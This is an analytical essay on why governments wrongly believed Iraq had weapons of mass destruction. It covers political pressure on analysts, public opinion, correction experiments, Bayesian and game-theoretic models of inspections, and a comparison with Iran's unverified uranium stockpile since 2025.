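By 2005 nearly everyone in Washington agreed that the estimate had been wrong, but not on why. The analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons all told the WMD Commission that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgment, and the commission found no evidence to contradict them. The CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. He thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but that the pressure was to write quickly for very senior readers. Kay told the Senate that many analysts had apologized to him for being wrong, and that none had blamed pressure from above.

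Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thought the inquiries had asked too narrow a question. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said investigators had basically asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and had predictably heard that nobody had. In his view, political influence on analysts is less direct. Officials who want a case for war keep asking about the same subjects, which draws analysts toward those subjects and away from others. Managers also approve drafts that suit the policy more readily than drafts that don't. Pillar said the commission had noticed this uneven treatment but had never asked the managers for their reasons. He thought they wanted to avoid sending officials unwelcome papers.

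Much in the commission's own report supports Pillar. The commission described analysts who expected a war, some of whom sensed that nobody would welcome a challenge to the accepted view. Working-level analysts in the CIA's center for weapons analysis said their managers rewarded conclusions that fitted the consensus. But the commission blamed poor management and habit more than politics. It cited a 2004 survey in which 17 percent of the center's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent in the CIA's analytic branch as a whole.

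A Carnegie Endowment article (2005) argued that the commission had contradicted itself by also describing two CIA analysts who had to leave their jobs after raising doubts. One had gone to Iraq after the invasion, concluded that Curveball was lying, and pressed his superiors to correct the record. His office director accused him of "making waves". The other wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical weapons. Both cases show what could happen to an analyst who questioned the 2002 estimate, but they date from late 2003 and so cannot show that anyone distorted it. The commission also reported that managers worried about how a retraction would look to the CIA's leadership and to "downtown", meaning the White House and other policymakers.

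*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark?* (2011), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, makes a stronger case for political influence, much of it based on timing. It holds that American and British analysts were candid about the limits of their knowledge until mid-2002. That summer both governments began to build public support for confronting Iraq, and the estimates became more alarming and lost most of their signs of doubt, though the analysts had little new information to justify the change.

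The jump in the chemical estimate, the missing caveats in the public paper and the agencies' rush to finish in three weeks all came after officials began making their case. But CIA analysts had made their mistakes about the aluminum tubes and Curveball in 2001, well before the public campaign began.

FPRI also argues that politics kept the agencies from changing their minds. Because they had published their conclusions, any later correction would have been a public admission of error. UN inspectors then spent almost four months in Iraq without finding an arsenal, but neither American nor British intelligence seriously reconsidered its main assumptions. This is the most convincing part of the case for political influence. In September 2002 analysts could say that nobody had been able to look for weapons, but that was no longer true by February 2003.

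FPRI also describes the case of Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's division chief for Europe, pursued him for months. According to FPRI, Sabri reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological plants and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. CIA officials were not interested, and one of Drumheller's subordinates heard that the issue was no longer intelligence but "regime change". But NBC News reported in 2006 that Sabri had also said Iraq still had chemical weapons. If he did, taking his information seriously would have made the CIA less worried about a nuclear bomb but more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons.

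Maria Ryan argues in *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance* that politics had driven American intelligence on Iraq since 1991, and that officials under George W. Bush only exaggerated an existing tendency. This helps explain why the belief was so widespread before he took office, but it does not easily explain why the nuclear estimates stayed cautious until 2001, even though removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998.

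Foreign intelligence services offer a partial test of whether political pressure for war explains the belief, because some of them worked for governments that opposed the war. According to Brookings (2016), the services of Israel, Russia, Britain, China and France all held views similar to Washington's. Germany's service was the most pessimistic and thought Iraq might have a nuclear weapon within three years, although no German leader was pressing it for a reason to invade.

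These services had not all reached their views independently, however. The WMD Commission found that they shared reports, and sometimes analysis, without identifying the sources, so one man's story could seem to come from several countries. Curveball was originally a German source. President Jacques Chirac of France, one of the few leaders to doubt the consensus, told Hans Blix that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". The services' agreement is good evidence that people could believe in the weapons without pressure from the White House, but it added little to the evidence that the weapons existed.

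Pillar himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that without political influence the agencies' judgments about Iraq's weapons would probably not have differed fundamentally, though they would have worded and emphasized some points differently. That seems about right for the October 2002 estimate. Politics probably mattered more in the following months, when the agencies did not reexamine their judgments despite having a reason to.

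### What officials told the public

The agencies made errors, but officials also chose what to say about the agencies' findings. The order that created the WMD Commission did not authorize it to examine those choices, and the Senate Intelligence Committee left them out of its first report in July 2004. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, promised to take them up after that year's election, but The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* reported that he later called such an inquiry pointless. The committee did not publish its findings on the officials' statements until June 2008, after Democrats had won control of the Senate.

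The committee compared five major speeches by Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and Colin Powell with the intelligence available at the time. It found that the agencies' estimates generally supported officials' statements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although the speakers often left out uncertainty or dissent. Officials went well beyond the intelligence when they suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. The intelligence contradicted statements that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in approving the report. Other Republicans objected that leading Democrats had read the same intelligence and made similar claims.

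Kaufmann had given a harsher account four years earlier. He argued that officials who had already decided on a policy picked whatever assessments would help to sell it, and that none of the errors came from the intelligence agencies. He quoted Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, who said in May 2003 that the administration had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on". The Senate's findings and the record of the tubes and Curveball suggest that the agencies were more to blame than Kaufmann allowed. He acknowledged that before inspections resumed, many outside experts thought Iraq probably had active chemical and biological programs.

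His explanation of how the public argument changed has held up better. Before 2002, Washington mainly debated whether the United States could stop Saddam from attacking his neighbors, and most experts thought it could. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote that Iraq would be unable to use such weapons because doing so would bring its own destruction. In 2002 officials began to ask instead whether anyone could deter Saddam from attacking Americans, perhaps through terrorists. People who had been satisfied with containing a regional dictator could now favor war without giving up any of their earlier beliefs.

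Support for an invasion fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent in August 2002, when the administration began its campaign, then rose to 66 percent in March 2003. Kaufmann gave four other reasons why the campaign worked: officials controlled the secret intelligence, people trusted the president on foreign policy, the press and the opposition failed to challenge him effectively, and the attacks of September 2001 had frightened the country. The political scientist Ronald Krebs debated this account with Kaufmann in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). Krebs later argued, with Jennifer Lobasz, that leading Democrats had already accepted Bush's description of a "war on terror", which left them little language for opposing him.

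Kaufmann's argument fits the Senate's findings well. Most people already believed that Iraq had the weapons, so officials only had to convince them that the weapons were an urgent danger to Americans. The statements that made this case had the least intelligence behind them.

Britain's inquiry, led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, published its report in July 2016 after seven years. Chilcot concluded that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that Britain had joined the invasion before peaceful options for disarmament had run out. He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the September 2002 dossier, but its staff had thought about how to promote it. Daniel Pruce of the communications office, quoted by FPRI, suggested publishing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee because that "makes it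 more interesting to the media".

Chilcot also criticized the intelligence officials. He wrote that the committee should have told Blair the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons. Neither the committee nor the ministers it served ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. In September 2002 one source had claimed that Iraq was putting chemical agents into glass containers. Somebody soon pointed out that chemical munitions do not normally use glass, and that the 1996 action film *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in glass beads. By February 2003 Britain's foreign intelligence service had concluded that the source was lying, but it did not tell Blair before the war.

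### What better analysis could have changed

The official inquiries tended to assume that better methods would have produced a better answer. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had led a small team that studied the failure for the government, doubted this in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He thought political bias and hindsight had weakened the American and British inquiries, which listed analysts' bad habits, such as ignoring negative evidence, without comparing Iraq with cases where analysts with the same habits had been right.

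One popular remedy was a "red team", a group assigned to argue the opposite case. Israeli intelligence had used one on Iraq before the war, but the team did not persuade its colleagues. Jervis took this as a reminder that many of the proposed reforms would not have changed the result.

In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, Robert Jervis argued that careful analysts would have been much less certain but would probably still have concluded that Saddam had active programs. People believed in the weapons mainly because the idea fit Saddam's past and his resistance to inspectors. Curveball and the tubes gave them specifics to cite. Without either, most would still have thought that Iraq was hiding something.

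Jervis is persuasive about October 2002, when no inspectors had been in Iraq for almost four years, but less so about March 2003. By then inspectors had visited the suspect sites, and the IAEA had seen the rocket engineers' files. An analyst who had started with modest confidence that the weapons existed would have had good reason to lower it further, but one who had reported "high confidence" had a reputation to protect. A more cautious estimate in October might therefore have made a difference by March, even if it had reached the same conclusion.

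It is harder to know whether lower confidence would have affected policy. Many members of Congress gave the nuclear threat as a main reason for voting to authorize force, and some might have voted differently if the agencies had told them plainly that the evidence was weak. Bush might have gone ahead anyway. After the attacks of 2001, Cheney reportedly argued that the government should treat even a one percent chance of a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction as a certainty. Anyone who reasoned that way would have acted the same whether the agencies were 90 percent confident or 50 percent.

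### Whether the weapons were the reason for the war

All these inquiries assumed that belief in Iraq's weapons was an important cause of the war, but many scholars disagree. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), the historian Joseph Stieb divides scholars of the war into a security school and a hegemony school.

Security scholars, such as the historian Melvyn Leffler, think Bush invaded mainly to protect the United States. The attacks of September 2001 had made him and his advisers angry and afraid, and they would no longer tolerate risks they had lived with before. Iraq seemed to combine a hostile ruler, banned weapons and links to terrorists. In this account, officials exaggerated the danger but sincerely believed it was growing.

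Hegemony scholars think the invasion's main purpose was to preserve or extend American dominance. Ahsan Butt calls it a "performative war", fought to restore a reputation for overwhelming power that the attacks had damaged. He argues that Iraq made a good target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular with Americans. Others in this school stress a wish to spread democracy through the Middle East. Pillar, who also belongs to this school, has written that the weapons were at most a secondary motive. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, doubted in his memoir that they were the principal cause and called them "the public face" of the decision.

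If the hegemony scholars are right, the United States might have invaded even if inspectors had accounted for every shell. Belief in the weapons would still explain how the government won support for the war, but it would explain much less about why the government wanted it.

Stieb finds that security scholars cannot easily explain why the United States chose Iraq. North Korea had a more advanced nuclear program, Iran did more to support terrorism, and Iraq had no part in the September 11 attacks. He finds that hegemony scholars cannot easily explain why the United States invaded in 2003, since American leaders had wanted dominance for decades but did not invade when the inspectors left in 1998. Few scholars on either side can imagine the invasion without the September 11 attacks.

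Some try to combine the two, using hegemony to explain the choice of Iraq and fear to explain the date. Stieb thinks this works only in part, because Bush cannot have been both set on removing Saddam whatever happened and open to disarming him peacefully. Leffler believes Bush sent the inspectors back as a real test and decided on war only in January 2003. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, believes the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by the end of 2001. If Mazarr is right, nothing Blix reported could have made much difference in Washington.

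New documents have not settled this. In October 2001 Blair wrote to Bush that they needed to "deal with Saddam" and could devise a strategy to carry out later. Leffler reads the letter as a sign that neither man was in a hurry to fight, while Butt reads it as a sign that they had already agreed on the goal and were discussing only when to act.

The military's precautions suggest that the belief was sincere. Troops crossed into Iraq in protective suits, and many had been vaccinated against anthrax and smallpox. But American forces made no careful effort to secure suspected weapons sites as they advanced, although terrorists might have taken whatever was there. Jervis admitted that he could not explain this if officials believed what they said, but noted that the rest of the occupation suggested incompetence. Planners who failed to guard ministries and museums could easily have neglected the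 weapons sites too.

The weapons issue may also explain more of the choice of Iraq than hegemony scholars allow. Stieb's own research describes a consensus in Washington during the 1990s that containment was failing and Saddam had to go. The unfinished inspections, the sanctions and the air patrols helped create that consensus. The United States had no similar twelve-year dispute with North Korea or Iran in which its pilots were dropping bombs every few weeks. Even if doubt about Iraq's weapons was not the president's main motive in 2003, it could have kept Iraq near the top of the list of enemies until then.

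The belief was probably also necessary for public support. Kaufmann found that when pollsters asked about invading Iraq to free its people, spread democracy or protect oil supplies, only small minorities were in favor.

### What the public went on believing

Before the war, 55 to 69 percent of Americans told pollsters that Iraq already had weapons of mass destruction. Kaufmann found that the figure had hardly changed a year after the invasion. Later polls by Harris Interactive and Fairleigh Dickinson University show that a large minority of Americans, and at times half, still believed some version of the claim.

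| Date | Statement about Iraq | Share of Americans who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2004 | It had weapons of mass destruction before the war | 57% |
| February to April 2004 | It still had weapons that nobody had found | 52% |
| February 2005 (Harris) | It had the weapons when the US invaded | 36% |
| July 2006 (Harris) | It had the weapons when the US invaded | 50% |
| December 2014 (Fairleigh Dickinson) | US forces found an active weapons program | 42% |

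The pollsters asked different questions, so their figures do not form a single trend. But Harris asked the same question in 2005 and 2006, and the share who said yes rose by 14 points. The second poll came a few weeks after Santorum announced that troops had found 500 munitions. His announcement may have caused part of the rise, though no one tested this.

Some of those who said yes may have read about the several thousand old chemical munitions that Iraq did have in 2003, and could truthfully say that it had such weapons. The 2014 result is harder to excuse, because American forces never found an active program.

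Belief in the weapons differed widely by party. In a 2012 survey designed by the political scientist Benjamin Valentino, 63 percent of Republicans said that Iraq had the weapons when the United States invaded, compared with 27 percent of independents and 15 percent of Democrats.

Many people also misunderstood the official findings. The Program on International Policy Attitudes at the University of Maryland polled voters in October 2004, shortly after Duelfer's report came out. Among Bush's supporters, 72 percent believed that Iraq had had either the weapons or a major program to develop them, and 57 percent thought that Duelfer had reached the same conclusion.

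### Experiments on corrections

Psychologists used the war to study whether people give up a false belief after hearing a correction. Stephan Lewandowsky and three colleagues published an early study, *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, in 2005. They asked several hundred people in the United States, Australia and Germany about supposed events of the invasion. Some had happened, some had been reported by the press and later retracted, and the researchers had made up the rest. Participants rated how likely each event was to be true and said whether they remembered a retraction.

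Australians and Germans were less inclined to believe stories that they knew the press had retracted. Americans, on average, believed those stories about as much as before, even when they remembered the retraction. The researchers attributed the difference to suspicion. People who already doubted the official reasons for the war were more willing to reject a false report about it, and there were more such people in Australia and Germany. But the survey compared people who had followed different news in different countries, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of suspicion from other differences between the groups.

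In an experiment published in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students at an American university a mock news story that quoted Bush on the risk of Saddam passing weapons to terrorists. Half the students, chosen at random, also read a paragraph on Duelfer's finding that Iraq had had no stockpiles or active production program. All the students, who took part in the fall of 2005, then rated their agreement with a long statement that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but hid or destroyed them in time.

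The correction made very liberal students less likely to agree with the statement, but it raised agreement among conservatives from about a third to nearly two-thirds. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect", and many journalists and academics came to treat it as a general law of politics.

The experiment was weak evidence for a general rule. Only a few dozen of the students were conservatives, and the statement combined several claims. A reader who was already sure the weapons existed could learn from Duelfer that nobody had found them and reasonably become more inclined to think that Saddam had hidden them. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with a simpler statement, the correction no longer increased agreement among conservatives as a group. It still did so only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem.

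Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, most of them politically divisive. They found no correction that reliably backfired. On average, people of every political persuasion moved toward the facts. In an earlier draft they had reported one exception, on Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when they replaced Nyhan and Reifler's long statement with a shorter one.

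Nyhan has since accepted that corrections usually work, at least to some extent. In a 2021 review he argued that false beliefs last because the effect of a correction often fades, many people never see it, and politicians and news outlets keep repeating the original claim to supporters who trust them. This explanation fits the polls on Iraq better than the backfire effect does. Most Americans read about Duelfer's report once, if at all, and many of Bush's supporters remembered it as saying the opposite.

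## Why a truthful denial was hard to believe

Governments in 2002 had to judge Iraq's denial without knowing whether it was true, whereas the psychologists who tested corrections already knew that Iraq had had no arsenal. Bias made governments worse at this, but even an unbiased one would have found it hard.

### What an empty search is worth

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim gives it odds of 9 to 1. The rule is:

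new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if the claim is false)

A government would deny having hidden weapons whether or not it had them. Since Iraq's denial was about as likely in either case, it gave others little reason to change their estimate of the odds that Iraq had weapons, and repeating it did not make it more credible.

A search can be stronger evidence than a denial. In an invented example, a government is 90 percent sure that a rival has hidden weapons. If the weapons exist, a search misses them 80 percent of the time. If they don't, every search comes up empty. Each empty search therefore multiplies the odds that the weapons exist by 0.8. The first lowers them from 9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, or 88 percent. After ten, they are slightly below even, at about 49 percent. But if the rival's hiding places always work, a search comes up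 empty whether or not the weapons exist, so no number of searches changes the government's belief.

Ten searches lower the belief that far only if they are independent, meaning that a hider who escaped the first is no more likely than before to escape the second. They are not independent if one system protects everything. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival, if it has weapons, also has an informer in the inspectors' office who always warns it in time. Without the informer, each search misses the weapons 60 percent of the time. The overall chance that the first search misses them is still 80 percent, so finding nothing lowers the belief as much as before, but later empty searches lower it much less.

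| Empty searches | Belief if searches are independent | Belief if there may be an informer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 49% | 82% |
| 30 | 1% | 82% |

The early searches in the last column nearly rule out a rival that has weapons but no informer. The remaining possibilities are that the rival has no weapons or that it has weapons and is warned before every search. More empty searches cannot distinguish between these.

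American beliefs about Iraq implied that every search could fail for the same reason. If weapons plants were on trucks, or special units kept moving launchers around the desert, a hundred searches could miss them as easily as one. By mid-February 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections. A small fraction of that number would have settled the matter if each inspection had had an independent chance of finding weapons.

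A government judging such a denial needs evidence about the suspected concealment system itself, and by then it had some. Blix had seen no convincing sign that Iraq knew in advance where his inspectors were going, which made a warning system less likely. A permanent wall blocked the route that Curveball's trucks were supposed to take. The rocket engineers' files accounted for the aluminum tubes, regardless of what Iraq might have been hiding elsewhere.

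The chance of a miss also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A dozen shells fit in a farm shed, but thousands of centrifuges need a large building, electricity and trained staff. If each search had a 50 percent chance of missing such a plant, five independent searches that found nothing would lower confidence that it existed from 90 percent to 22 percent. The inspections of 2002 and 2003 should therefore have greatly weakened the belief that Iraq had a nuclear program, though they gave little reason to doubt that a few forgotten shells remained.

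A government's initial confidence also mattered. The ten independent searches that left the first government 49 percent confident would have lowered the confidence of a government that started at 50 percent to about 10 percent.

### Acting on a small chance

A government can lower its estimate of a threat without changing its policy. Suppose it can only use force or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if nobody stops it, and C the loss from stopping it by force. Force has the lower expected loss whenever p × L is greater than C. If L is 50 and C is 1, both invented figures, that is true at any probability above 2 percent. This government would fight at 88 percent, at 49 and at 10, so most of what inspectors could achieve would not change its decision.

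The result depends heavily on the figures and on the alternatives. If the war causes a loss of 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Iraq also always presented alternatives to war besides doing nothing. If keeping inspectors there costs very little and cuts the chance of an undetected weapon from 10 percent to 1, a war would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5 while causing a loss of 1. Cheney's reported rule, that a one percent chance should count as a certainty, leaves out this arithmetic.

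In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), a blog summary of their article *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat nuclear weapons as an expensive investment that pays off only later. If the United States could see every step a rival took, it could threaten to attack as soon as work on a bomb began. The rival would know this and wouldn't start, so there would be no war. But if the rival might build in secret, the United States may have to choose between attacking without proof and discovering the bomb too late.

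William Spaniel, then a doctoral student in political science, reduced the argument to a game in which each side moves without seeing what the other has done. In an example with invented numbers, the stronger state loses 10 if it attacks, whether or not its rival is arming, and 50 if it fails to stop a bomb. A bomb is worth 8 to the weaker state, which gives up 2 to build one and loses the bomb if attacked.

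Neither side can always do the same thing. If the stronger state never attacked, its rival would build weapons. If the rival always built them, the stronger state would attack every time, so the rival would do better to save its money. But if the rival never built them, the stronger state would have no reason to attack.

In the only stable outcome, both states act unpredictably. The rival builds a bomb one time in five, which makes the stronger state's expected loss from waiting 10, the same as its loss from attacking. The stronger state attacks three times in four, which makes the rival's expected gain from a bomb 2, the same as its loss from building one. Four out of five attacks therefore hit a country that has built nothing.

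The stronger state in this game attacks even though it knows its target is probably disarmed. In their reply to Spaniel, Debs and Monteiro call such a war "mistaken" but not accidental. They also say his one-round game leaves out much of their own model, in which the two states face each other repeatedly.

Debs and Monteiro think Washington's main aim in Iraq was to stop a suspected nuclear program from succeeding. The United States could hardly have removed Saddam if he had the bomb, but its leaders expected a war to be fairly easy if he didn't, because they had won easily in 1991. The attacks of September 2001 made them doubt that their intelligence agencies would notice a danger in time. They also began to worry that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists, based on intelligence that Debs and Monteiro call "flimsy".

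The theory also offers a reason why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea. North Korea could have done enormous damage to American allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war there would have been far more damaging. The United States also had less to gain from one, since it had few military options against North Korea even before North Korea had a bomb.

This is one of the better explanations of why Washington chose Iraq, but it fits the arguments of 2002 better than the facts of March 2003. It depends on nuclear weapons, which were the weapons inspectors had come closest to ruling out. Debs and Monteiro answer that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programs, it might still have feared missing a later one. That is logically sound, but it means that no evidence about Iraq's present conduct could have prevented the war, which makes the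 state of its weapons in 2003 almost irrelevant.

### Strategy or self-deception

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), the political scientist David Lake had already argued that this kind of calculation could not explain the war by itself. He blamed both governments for deluding themselves. Washington did not seek out the best information on what the war would cost and ignored evidence that the weapons programs had ended. Saddam misjudged how determined the Americans were and sent mixed signals to several audiences at once. Lake also thought the standard theory neglected domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after a victory. He wanted a new theory of war that took account of how people actually think.

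Lake also objected that uncertainty and untrustworthy promises exist between all rival states and so cannot explain a particular war. Debs and Monteiro reply that these problems are worse in some places than others. They expect war to be more likely when a state has poor information about a rival's arming, and when it fears a large shift in power that it could prevent with little loss. In their view, Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational. He hoped that France or Russia would block an invasion, and that if they failed, American casualties would turn the American public against the war.

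They concede, however, that their framework cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be such a momentous change. This concession supports much of Lake's argument. In their theory, a government decides by combining a probability, a loss and a cost. The American government got the probability badly wrong for reasons that had little to do with strategy. For example, the CIA refused to get the specifications of the Italian rocket because it had already made up its mind about the tubes.

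But Lake's evidence does not show that bias was necessary for the war. An unbiased government that put the chance of a secret nuclear program at 20 percent, and feared the consequences as much as Bush's advisers did, might also have attacked. Bias made the case for war look much stronger than it was, which would have mattered most to people who were less afraid, including many in Congress and the public.

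Spaniel objected on different grounds. He argued that inspections are useful even when they cannot prove anything, because they close off the easiest places to build weapons and so make a program more expensive. Suppose a bomb would bring a state concessions worth 10. If the bomb costs 3 to build, the state gains 7 by building it, so its rivals must offer 7 to prevent that. If inspections raise the cost to 8, an offer worth 2 is enough. The state's promise not to build then becomes believable because the state would gain nothing by breaking it.

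By this reasoning, the United States did not need perfect information in early 2003. Iraq was cooperating under pressure from some 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, and inspectors had made a secret program very hard to run. Spaniel thought that a government worried mainly about uncertainty would have tried to negotiate at that point, but the Bush administration did not. Debs and Monteiro replied that Spaniel had relied on Blix's memoir, and that Blix's reports to the Security Council were ambiguous right up to the war. Blix's reports on chemical and biological weapons were ambiguous, but ElBaradei's report on nuclear weapons was not, and nuclear weapons matter most in Debs and Monteiro's own theory.

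### What Iraq risked by opening up

A state can also have reasons to leave a true denial unproven. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modeled one in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), in which a big power faces a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction. If the small power has none and lets inspectors in, it shows that it is defenseless. If it refuses, the big power cannot tell it apart from an armed state and may decide not to attack.

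Ambiguity therefore gives the small power some of the protection of real weapons without the expense, and makes the small power less likely to build them. So forcing every small power to accept inspections might lead more of them to arm.

Some of Iraq's behavior fits this model. Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years after 1998 and did not rebuild its arsenal. Its public denials are also consistent with the model, since they were easy to make and left the doubt in place. But the ISG attributed Saddam's restraint to sanctions, and Braut-Hegghammer found no sign in the captured records of a deliberate policy of ambiguity.

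The model also includes only one big power, while Saddam had several enemies. Any doubt about Iraq's weapons that made Iran more cautious would also have given the United States a reason to attack. Spaniel suggests that bluffing Iran was worth an occasional American bombing, and that Saddam stopped bluffing when an invasion force arrived. The timing fits, but fear of the invasion would explain his cooperation just as well if he had never bluffed.

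In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state has disarmed may also reveal where its army is weak, how its leaders communicate and which buildings an enemy should bomb. An agreement can work only if some level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other. If a state keeps its weapons and its other military secrets in the same places, there may be no such level. Iraq after 1991 is one of their three main cases, along with the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War.

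The disputes over access to Iraqi sites support this argument. The organizations that guarded Saddam had also hidden the weapons documents, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his military. The argument may also help explain why the nuclear inspections went better than the others, since the IAEA could do much of its work in laboratories and factories without learning anything useful about Saddam's bodyguards.

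Coe and Vaynman's argument about fear of exposure does not explain the false declarations nearly as well. An honest figure for the anthrax Iraq made in 1990 would not have helped anyone bomb Baghdad in 1998, and the cheater's dilemma better explains why Iraq withheld it. Fear of exposure also fails to explain why Iraq hid weapons in April 1991, when it simply wanted to keep them. But the argument explains Iraq's treatment of the inspectors from 1996 on better than deliberate ambiguity does.

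### Iran's uranium since June 2025

These ideas can be tested on Iran's nuclear program, where outsiders do not yet know the answer. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. On 12 June its governing board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement, under which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

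The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), issued on 4 June, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks started, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) noted that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this doesn't mean Iran has one.

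The agency has not been able to check that uranium since, and its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, does not change that. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Grossi still cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material from peaceful use. The agency does not know the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are.

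Inspectors visited most of the undamaged sites at least once before a second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Since then they have been able to inspect only the Bushehr power plant. They have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they do not know how many centrifuges it has. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan last year, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

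The agency has used commercial satellite images to fill some of the gap. In early 2026 it saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The vehicles might have been moving the uranium, guarding it or clearing rubble. Grossi said in October that nothing indicated Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic newspaper report *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment, but the agency cannot confirm this.

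Western governments have responded with both pressure and force:

- In September 2025 the European powers brought back UN sanctions. They cited Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the agency, to clarify the status of its uranium and to talk directly with the United States, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.
- The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, one day after the agency reported that it could not verify the stockpile. President Donald Trump has long said that the war's purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon.
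- In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.
- By November the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.
- On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

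Iraq's 6,500 unaccounted-for bombs may never have existed, but inspectors had measured nearly all of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium before they lost track of it. They don't know where it is now or what Iran has done with it. It may be under rubble, and Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that it had not moved.

Inspectors have not searched the bombed sites in Iran, so a government that thought in June 2025 that Iran probably meant to build a bomb has had no inspection result since then that could change its mind. Iran's denials cannot help much, for the same reason Iraq's could not.

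Iran's explanation for keeping inspectors out is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it complained of "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by Trump against its nuclear facilities. An inspector who confirmed where the uranium was would also confirm a target for two governments that have bombed the program twice. Iran also called the American reward "appalling" and suggested it could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

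Iran's fear is reasonable, but a government secretly enriching the uranium further would offer the same excuse, so the refusal is weak evidence either way. The refusal is somewhat harder to defend at sites that nobody has bombed, such as the Tehran research reactor, where Iran has also turned inspectors away this year.

Debs and Monteiro's theory broadly fits the attacks of February 2026. Two powers that feared a nuclear Iran struck while they could not see what it was doing. The attack came soon after the report, but an operation of that size takes longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the report caused it. Talks with Iran had also ended without a deal on 26 February.

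In 2013 Debs and Monteiro opposed a preventive war against Iran. They expected it to be costly and thought a limited strike would probably not end Iran's nuclear program, which might speed up afterward. They also thought an Iranian bomb would have relatively little effect, because American and Israeli nuclear weapons would deter its use. Leaders in Washington and Jerusalem evidently weighed these costs and dangers differently. The theory takes such judgments as given and can show how they lead to war or peace.

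Grossi's statement about the bombed sites is some evidence against the prediction that Iran would speed up its work, though his agency could not have seen work elsewhere. It could have seen much more before June 2025. The strikes damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but also led to the loss of the inspections that would have shown how much of the program was left. Similarly, four days of bombing in Iraq in December 1998 were followed by almost four years without inspectors.

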